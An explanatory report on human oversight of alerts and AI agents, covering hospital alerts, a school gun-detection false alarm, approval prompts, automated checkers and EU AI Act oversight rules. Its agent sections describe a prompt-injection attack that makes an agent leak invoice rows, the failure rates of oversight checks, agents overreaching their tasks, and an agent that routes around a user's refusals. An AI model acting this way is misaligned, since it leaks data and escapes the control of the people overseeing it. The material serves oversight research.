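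In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but kidney injury worsened in fewer patients when alerts were used. The alerts also seem to have changed what clinicians did. Those who received them consulted kidney specialists more often, used more dialysis, and gave fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys.

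This research also gives a reason to be careful with COMPOSER's 17%. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies of kidney alerts found better patient outcomes. The three earlier randomised trials found less benefit and, in some groups, possible harm.

A before-and-after study can mislead if an alert changes who gets the diagnosis. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients diagnosed with sepsis die. The hospital then introduces an alert, and staff also diagnose 200 patients with milder sepsis whom they would previously have missed, 4 of whom die. Mortality among diagnosed patients falls from 10% to 8.7% (104 of 1,200), a relative fall of 13%, although the alert has saved nobody.

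Something similar may have happened in *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, a before-and-after study at a South American teaching hospital. Staff received a kidney alert along with a care bundle, a set list of treatment steps. Mortality fell, which the researchers suggest may be partly because more patients stayed at the mildest stage of injury. Prompt treatment may have stopped injuries from getting worse, or the alert may have picked up more mild ones, but we can't tell which from the study.

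### Better comparisons since then

A hospital that can't randomise can at least compare itself with units that didn't get the alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes such a study of CHARTwatch, a Canadian system that predicts deterioration. It covered 13,649 admissions to general medicine, where staff got the alerts, and 8,470 to specialist units, where they didn't. The method subtracts one change from the other:

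effect = (after − before, with alerts) − (after − before, without alerts)

If deaths fell from 3% to 2% with alerts and from 3% to 2.5% without them, the estimated effect of the alerts is half a percentage point. Comparing the two falls removes the effect of changes across the whole hospital, such as a new infection policy, but not of changes only in general medicine, such as a new head of department.

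Alerts could also go to charge nurses, who run each shift, as well as to bedside nurses. With CHARTwatch, charge nurses used the risk information when assigning patients to staff. A charge nurse can give a high-risk patient to a colleague with more time, which the patient's own nurse or a remote screener usually can't do. Charge nurses need the information before assigning patients, so a list at handover may suit them better than a pop-up.

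None of these studies compared direct and screened alerts in the same hospital. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) reviewed research published up to May 2025 and found the studies too different in design, setting and outcome to pool. The argument for a first reviewer therefore rests mostly on calculations like those in the table above, and on the assumption that real screeners are accurate enough for screening to help.

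### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

In one case outside medicine, a school district's reviewers were right and the arrangement still failed. Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland use Omnilert, an AI system that searches security-camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025, it flagged a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of Doritos after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

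| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7.05 to 7.06 p.m. | Three safety officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers drew their guns, then handcuffed and searched the student. According to a lawsuit filed in November 2026, they did the same to three friends who were waiting with him.

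The three reviewers were the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager, and a state school-safety facilitator who works with the county police. Under the district's procedure, the reviewers decide whether to call the police, and a cancelled alert leads to no further action. Other staff receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness". The Baltimore Banner reports that, according to Maryland's Inspector General for Education, 15 people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police.

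The principal was one of them, and she didn't know her colleagues had cancelled the alert. She opened it from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The Inspector General found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that message only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

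The lawsuit gives a less forgiving account. In *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* (WMAR-2 News), one of the students' lawyers says the principal overrode the cancellation and questions whether she had the authority. *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports the complaint's claim that she opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent the school's officer a screenshot. No court had ruled on these allegations when that article appeared. The main fault lies in how the system displayed the cancellation if she missed it, but if she saw it and disagreed, she needed a proper way to challenge it.

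The alerts clearly needed screening. The Banner reports that fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts required staff to notify the police. Some of the others may have been correct but needed no response, such as an alert about a police officer's gun, so this figure doesn't establish the false-positive rate of more than 99% that some news reports give. The students' lawyer puts the number of false positives in the county at 12 a day. If he is right, sending every alert straight to the police would bring officers to schools a dozen times a day unnecessarily.

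According to the complaint, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. It isn't clear what Omnilert means by that number, but a principal could easily read it as a nine-in-ten chance of a gun. The district's records suggest the chance was far lower.

### Showing everyone the current status

In San Diego, a nurse decides whether to tell the physician about an alert. At Kenwood, according to the complaint as reported by IBTimes UK, Omnilert's monitoring team looked at an image and approved the alert before forwarding it. The alert then went to 15 people before the district's reviewers had checked it, so their decision could reach those people only in a second message. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation. But people may not read a second message, especially when the first contains a picture of what may be a gun.

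An alert that goes to several people therefore needs a visible current status, which changes for all of them at once. The wording here is invented:

| Status | What everyone sees on the alert | What the principal can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | "Possible gun. School Safety is checking (since 7.04)" | Report anything she can see herself |
| Confirmed | "Gun confirmed at 7.06. Police are coming" | Start the emergency plan |
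| Cancelled | "Cancelled at 7.06 by School Safety: no gun seen" | Nothing, or press "I disagree" |
| Disputed | "Reopened at 7.17 by the principal. School Safety is checking again" | Speak to the reviewer, whom the system calls for her |

The status should be on the image itself and stay there when someone zooms in, so that a screenshot of a cancelled alert includes the word "Cancelled". A link in an old text message should show the alert's current status, even if it has changed since the system sent the message.

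The police need to see the same alert status. *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* (WMAR-2 News) reports the Inspector General's finding that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. The alert had gone to ten police recipients, and the facilitator who helped cancel it worked with the county police, yet the precinct still sent officers. A dispatcher who could look up the alert by school and time would have seen the cancellation before any officers left.

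The reviewers could one day cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal who can see the person from her window must be able to tell them so. Omnilert's rule that "a canceled alert must stay canceled" is therefore too strict. The "disputed" status lets the principal challenge the cancellation without starting a separate chain of phone calls in which nobody knows about the first decision.

The changes after the incident were mostly training. The district retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025, and told principals to take concerns directly to one of two senior officials. The county police said they would remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. The Inspector General recommended training twice a year, a review of how many people get alerts, and a move from text messages to Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district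 said it would adopt these recommendations. The app is the most promising measure because it can update an alert that someone has already received, whereas training relies on a frightened principal remembering to look for a second message.

Hospitals can use the same idea. When an emergency nurse decides not to pass on a sepsis alert, the patient's chart could show "Checked by nurse at 14:10, not passed on: fever explained by recent surgery". A colleague taking over at 15:00 would know someone has looked at the alert, and could reopen it if the patient's blood pressure has fallen since.

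## Does asking a person to approve each action of an AI agent work?

An alert usually reports something that has already happened or begun. Many AI agents have an earlier safeguard, the approval prompt, which lets a person allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it.

Approval prompts arise in a loop that starts when a language model proposes an action, such as deleting a file or sending an email. The software around the model checks the action against the user's permission settings, then carries it out, blocks it or asks the user. The model receives the result and proposes its next action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a session can run through hundreds of these cycles.

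How often an agent asks for approval depends on the product. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, two from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Four relied at least partly on frequent prompts. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve any in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no permission settings, and the agent opened Gmail without asking.

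Some settings also worked differently from what their labels suggest. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking for approval, even though it was set to "Needs approval". In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users could not withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it in a session. An office worker who wrongly believes that her agent will always ask has less reason to watch it. Companies change these products often, so the details may already be out of date.

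### A command doesn't show its consequence

To answer an approval prompt well, a person needs to know what the action will change, but many prompts show only the command. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever instructions the file contains, so a programmer can't tell what she is approving unless she opens the file.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Missing or inadequate user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to support a decision (a few reports fall into both groups). People tend to publish dramatic failures, and 83 of the reports describe a weakness without demonstrated harm, so these counts don't measure how often approval fails.

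Describing each action in plain language solves only part of the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent much like the office worker's. The user asks it to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note, an attack known as prompt injection, lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Some steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

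The user has approved the auditor, the file name is ordinary, and sending a file is part of the task. Even someone who read this prompt with full attention would have good reason to click "allow", because the problem is in how the agent made the file.

### How closely do people read the prompts?

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published later, in August 2026, put the figure at 97%.

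These approval rates, like the override rates of hospital alerts, don't show how carefully people check requests, because most may be harmless. To measure attention, Anthropic had dangerous commands planted among the prompts, much as the Duolingo researchers planted fake alerts.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a specially built environment, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text was different. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its automatic checker, a model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The published figures imply this breakdown:

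| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the checker stopped 89%. Adding the people's refusals to the checker's would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the swap for each tester. Testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, and they might have missed the command at any point.

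Anthropic published these results to justify its plan to make the checker the default for many customers. It also promotes the checker as a way to let agents work longer without interruption. The testers may have been less careful than people whose own files were at risk. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so readers also need the false-alarm rate.

These weaknesses probably don't account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often an office worker would stop a wrong payment.

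Programmers' own accounts are more favourable. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful reading defeats the purpose of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

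Most respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, a designer could save their attention by dropping the routine prompts. But these are self-reports from volunteers, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved commands that needed this scrutiny.

### Rules that users write in advance

A person could instead decide once, before the agent starts, what it may do. The best test of this idea on people who don't write software is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan preregistered the experiment, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data, and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry.

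The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. It attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond them. Prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount.

One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model approved eight necessary actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions outside those categories went ahead automatically.

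| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching requests approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than people who approved every action, with an adjusted gap of 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap compared with the model's review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts, but setting them took up most of the time saved.

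The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". They therefore still had to make most decisions during the day, and they usually approved. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 by hand and "allow" rules permitted the other 15. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any necessary action. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, though they couldn't know in advance what the agent would try.

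It isn't clear why this group approved so many requests. People who would have refused may have already written "never" rules, leaving more permissive participants to answer the prompts. That can't fully explain it, because the group also blocked fewer actions in total, including those its rules stopped. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference.

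Approving an "overreach" is also not always a mistake. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, including a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the call, and some may have liked the idea. Nobody's money or data was at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

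Yan suggests showing people which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them, and offering narrower rules. For example, after several approved emails to one supplier, the invoice agent could suggest always allowing emails to that supplier. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or time pressure rather than a real preference. The user should therefore confirm such a rule separately, when she isn't trying to get the agent moving again.

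Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan tested a model that sorts agents' tools into categories based on their descriptions. With a simulated "never" rule for each type of action, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A worker who has forbidden deletions would not expect a vague tool description to let one through.

### Stating the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested a prompt that shows the user what the action would do. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and adds a sentence on the combined effect. In the auditor example, the prompt states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, so sending it would share those rows with the auditor. It links to the steps behind this claim but doesn't state whether the action breaks the restriction.

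Eighty unpaid volunteers from social media communities each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They saw one of four screens, with 20 people per screen:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
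| The same facts with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted result was 7.9 points better than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people let through 7 of 30 with each of the fuller screens, so a single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

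Better prompts also take longer to read. If the invoice agent asked about each of its 214 matches, the office worker would spend about an hour on prompts with the short description, or about two hours on prompts that state the consequence. She would have to save the fuller prompt for a few actions, such as payments and emails to people outside the company.

The trade-off also changes when violations are rare. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe, and people refuse requests at the same rates as in the experiment. Compared with the short description, stating the consequence would lead people to refuse about three more unsafe actions and about 58 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if an unsafe action does at least 19 times as much harm as a needless refusal, which is plausible for leaked payroll data but not for a misfiled receipt. The actual rates would probably differ,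 since people miss a larger share of signals when they are rare.

A consequence statement is also only as accurate as the record it is based on. Hossain and colleagues built software that traces where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations. For violations that built up over several steps, it detected 86% with complete records and 64% when part of the record was missing. If the software misses the connection between the invoice rows and the attachment, the prompt will look reassuring. Hossain and colleagues therefore want it to show where evidence is missing. They have not yet tested whether people notice a wrong summary.

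### Reviewing a plan or a finished batch

People seem to engage more with a plan than with single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work at a level people can judge, and they see it before they are waiting for the next step. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

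Approving a plan also can't protect against problems that arise later. In the auditor example, the plan could have been sound, because the agent encountered the planted instructions only after it had started. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do. The software would need to compare each action with the approved plan and ask for approval again when they differ.

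Another option is to let the agent work on a draft and have the person review all the changes at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps the agent's changes apart from the user's real files until the user accepts them. It asks for approval during the work only when the agent needs sensitive access. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes stayed in the draft, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system interrupted users less often and matched the usual success rate of 99%. These results don't measure how many bad changes people would notice in the final review.

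With this approach, the office worker would review all the ledger changes together before the March accounts close. She could sort them by amount or compare the opening and closing balances, which she can't do when the matches arrive one at a time. But she might still skim the 214 lines and accept them all. A draft also can't hold back the effects of every action, because an agent can't take back a secret it has read or a payment it has sent.

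### An automatic checker with a person for exceptions

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated checker handles most approvals instead of a person. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decisions. Simpler rules allow some actions outright, and a fast filter that leans towards blocking checks the rest. If the filter flags an action, the checker examines it more slowly. When the checker blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

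The share of harmful actions the checker misses depends on the test:

| What Anthropic tested | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent overreached | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

The real actions are the most informative, but there were only 52, so the true share missed could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the work's history. According to the same source, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary work by the company's employees.

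Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of which overreach. At these rates, the checker would stop about eight of the ten and wrongly block about 40 others. A person who had to rule on every block would see about 48 requests instead of 10,000, which is few enough to examine properly. She would still approve most of them, since only about one in six would be a real problem.

In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 necessary actions. A checker's value therefore depends heavily on what happens to the actions it flags. In Anthropic's version, the block stands unless the user intervenes, and for some actions, such as sending confidential code outside the company, she has to leave auto mode or do it herself.

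Evidence from real use also favours the checker, but it is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The checker may not account for the whole difference, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical. In a commissioned test, none of 720 prompt-injection attacks succeeded, but this is even weaker evidence for the checker because the same models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks without it.

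Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own software, which blocked an action if it recognised a violation or lacked the evidence to decide. Harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent and from 58 to 7 on another, but each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. They suggest sending the undecided cases to a person, with a note of the missing evidence.

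A refusal also has to be clear to the agent. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a programmer who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still following the limits he had set. If the office worker refuses to let the agent send a file of invoice rows, it might paste the rows into an email instead. The prompt could offer two kinds of refusal, "Don't send this file" and "Don't share these figures in any form".

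### What doesn't carry over from programmers

Most of this evidence comes from software work, and the remedies differ in whether anyone has tried them on other people:

| Remedy | Tested on people who don't write software? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Yes, by Yan | No more overreach blocked with 10 or 11 prompts than with 18 |
| Consequence stated in the prompt | Unclear, as Hossain and colleagues don't give participants' occupations | Fewer unsafe approvals, but uncertain compared with a full log |
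| Review of a whole plan | No | Programmers reject plans far more often than single actions |
| Rules set in advance | Yes, by Yan | Less overreach blocked |
| Checker, with a person for exceptions | Yes, by Yan | People approved nearly half of what the model referred to them |

The result for fewer prompts doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, and Anthropic's testers did worst after 50. Yan's study can't show whether cutting 200 prompts to 20 would help an office worker at the end of a long day. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test this, but they argue from earlier research that it should, because people's attention is limited. They also warn that if developers train agents on the approvals of tired people, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

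Programmers have safeguards that most offices lack. They usually keep every earlier version of their files, so Anthropic can let its agent edit files within a project without consulting the checker. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of respondents reviewed an agent's changes by hand, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. An accounts department has no such environment for an agent that deals with its suppliers.

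The checker's rules may not suit office work either. Anthropic's standard rules cover dangers such as deleting stored data, switching off security logs and changing software that customers are using. Paying the same invoice twice breaks none of these rules and looks like any other payment. The office worker who knows which supplier bills twice by mistake could catch it.

This has mattered more since 22 October 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for several types of subscription, not only in Claude Code. Its published data cover only Claude Code. The company still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its own testers did that kind of review badly. People may review more carefully when they know a decision is important, but the study didn't test this.

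The office worker's agent could combine several of these remedies. It could hold ledger changes in a draft for a single review, never send invoice rows outside the company, and ask her to approve each payment above a set amount, stating the consequence. She would then answer perhaps five prompts a day about suppliers she knows. None of these studies tested this combination on office workers, and she could still come to approve even five prompts a day out of habit.

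## How can an interface be tested, and what does the law require?

An employer could test whether the office worker still reads her five daily prompts by occasionally adding one for a payment she should refuse. The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but its article on oversight doesn't explicitly require such a test. The article mostly lists what overseers must be able to do, and there is no agreed way yet to prove that they can do it.

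### What Article 14 asks for

The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop an AI system, and deployers, which use it in their work. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, including through "appropriate human-machine interface tools". This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, before selling the system that produces the nurse's deterioration score, the provider should consider whether a hospital might use the score to decide who can go home.

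The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The overseer should then be able to do five things. The examples here are invented:

| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | Example for the nurse's risk score |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | The screen marks patients unlike those in the developers' tests |
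| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Her training includes cases in which the score was wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows that of seven patients with a score of 14%, about one will deteriorate |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can reject a score and record why |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can switch it off, and the ward goes back to scheduled checks by hand |

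These items largely correspond to noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, but the one on automation bias is weak. It requires only awareness of the bias, and a nurse could be aware of it and still follow a wrong score. An instruction to look for independent evidence, like the one the Duolingo proctors received, would be a stronger requirement. The item also covers only relying too much on AI. Penda's clinical officers more often neglected good advice, and no item in Article 14 specifically addresses that.

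Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in those fields.

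The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict may copy its mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% (20% × 20%). But if the second reviewer adopts the first one's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, both will confirm 12%. EDPS, the EU privacy watchdog, also distinguishes between reviewers who work in sequence and those who work in parallel without knowing each other's decisions. Even in parallel, both reviewers look at the same blurred photograph, so their mistakes will tend to coincide and the 4% is optimistic.

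### What employers must do, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

If a deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the deployer must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The logs could help a hospital notice such a problem, provided they record what the nurse did as well as what the system displayed.

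According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often assume that an organisational chart documents their human oversight. But a chart that lists the ward manager as responsible for the score doesn't show whether she has time to look at it.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. A 2026 amendment postponed both to dates that depend on the type of system, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, which include education, employment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. The law firm Reed Smith notes that this second group still includes medical devices, but no longer includes AI built into products under the EU's machinery regulation.

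A system that ranks job applicants would therefore come under Article 14 in December 2027. The nurse's score would probably follow in August 2028 if it counts as a high-risk medical device. The invoice agent is probably in neither group because matching invoices to payments isn't a listed use, so the office worker may never benefit from these rules.

Mondaq reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a company can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by having a person sign off every decision. The guidelines also treat linked systems as one. If one agent summarises job applications and another scores the summaries, the company can't claim that the first only writes summaries.

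### What the EU's privacy watchdog advises

The EDPS advice of September 2025 describes how oversight fails in practice, often in organisations that had formally provided for it, rather than interpreting the law. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

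Operators who have good information and a working control may still make unfair decisions. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which an interface can't do much about.

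EDPS gives some advice on interfaces, most of it general. It says designers should hand over control early enough for a person to think, and limit the amount of information without oversimplifying it. They should also be careful with details such as colour, which can lead an operator to accept a decision too quickly. Penda's green tick is an example of such a detail.

The advice on training is that operators should see real examples of the system's failures and learn how to respond to the common ones. EDPS cites research in which experiencing failures during training reduced automation bias. The office worker who uses the invoice agent would probably learn more from an hour spent on 20 wrong matches from last year than from an hour on how language models work.

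The EDPS also wants regular external audits that cover the operators as well as the software. An auditor would check how often operators simply follow the system, whether they have time to disagree, and whether they should record their own judgment before seeing the system's.

### Checklists or experiments?

Many companies will try to show compliance by following technical standards. When the EU formally recognises a standard for this purpose, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first such standard for the AI Act covers quality management, not human oversight.

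The oversight standard is still a draft. The German standards institute's edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. Other clauses cover the time people have to react, overload, and cases in which real-time human intervention isn't technically feasible. Public comment on DIN's edition closed on 7 October 2026. "Testing for automation bias" could mean anything from a questionnaire to an experiment with planted errors, so what the standard requires will depend heavily on its final wording. In November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how these standards are developed, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

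Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the choice as a range with checklists at one end and experiments at the other. The left column below paraphrases their sample checklist items, and the right column gives invented measurements that could replace them:

| Checklist item | What an experiment could measure |
|---|---|
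| The overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI | The share of planted wrong outputs she accepts |
| The overseer has had adequate training on the system's limits | The share of cases outside those limits that she spots |
| There is a stop button | The time from a planted fault to a safe stop |

A checklist is cheap, and an auditor without a background in psychology can use it. But it doesn't test whether the features work. The Uber test car would have passed the item on stopping, because its operator could brake or steer at any moment. The Polish employment service would have passed an item on overrides. A longer list wouldn't necessarily help, since there is no natural limit to how many items to include or how specific to make them.

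Experiments measure the result directly, but they need specialists and money, and their findings may not apply to another workplace. It is unclear how often a company should repeat them, for example after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues add that some goals have no agreed right answer to test against. For example, definitions of fairness conflict, so an experimenter who plants "unfair" outputs has to choose one definition.

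Langer and colleagues warn that without a standard, small companies might avoid AI because they can't tell what the law demands, while others could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible. They suggest using the checklist first, then an experiment if the result is unclear. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as it would have for Uber. It would be better to decide whether to require an experiment based on how severe and reversible a mistake would be.

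The provider and deployer could also share the cost of testing. Article 14 already divides oversight measures between them, so the provider could run a large experiment on the interface and each hospital could run a smaller check with its own staff. Langer and colleagues offer arguments but no data, and nobody has yet shown that this division would work.

### Planting errors

A tester who plants errors in the AI's outputs knows the right answers in advance, and so can count how many errors the operator misses. This can't be done in ordinary work, where nobody knows which outputs are wrong.

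The established example is Threat Image Projection, used in airport baggage screening. As EDPS describes it, the software shows screeners realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable moments while they examine X-rays of bags, then immediately tells them whether they caught or missed each one. This measures performance, gives practice at a rare task, and provides feedback that real work seldom does. EDPS says that this keeps screeners vigilant but gives no figures for how well it works.

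Suppose a hospital wants to know how often nurses catch a patient whom the deterioration score has wrongly rated as low risk. A realistic test would keep the looser alert setting's rate of four misses per 1,000 patients. It would use copies of old records, so that no real patient depended on the answer:

| | Realistic rate | Inflated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted misses | 60 | 60 |
| Share of records with a planted miss | 0.4% | 10% |
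| Records needed | 15,000 | 600 |
| Total time at 15 seconds a record | 62.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Time for each of 30 nurses | About 2 hours | 5 minutes |

The test with the inflated error rate is far cheaper, but it would probably overstate the nurses' performance, because errors would be common and five minutes is too short for attention to fade. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more prompts, which a short test would have missed.

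The people in the test should be those who will use the system. Students and online volunteers may know less about the job, but they are also less tired and have no queue of patients. The test should also include different kinds of errors. If it includes only obviously wrong scores, testers will learn little about how users handle a plausible score based on a slipping blood-pressure cuff. Some errors should be false alerts and others missing alerts, because a nurse who is good at dismissing false alerts may still trust the system when it wrongly shows no alert.

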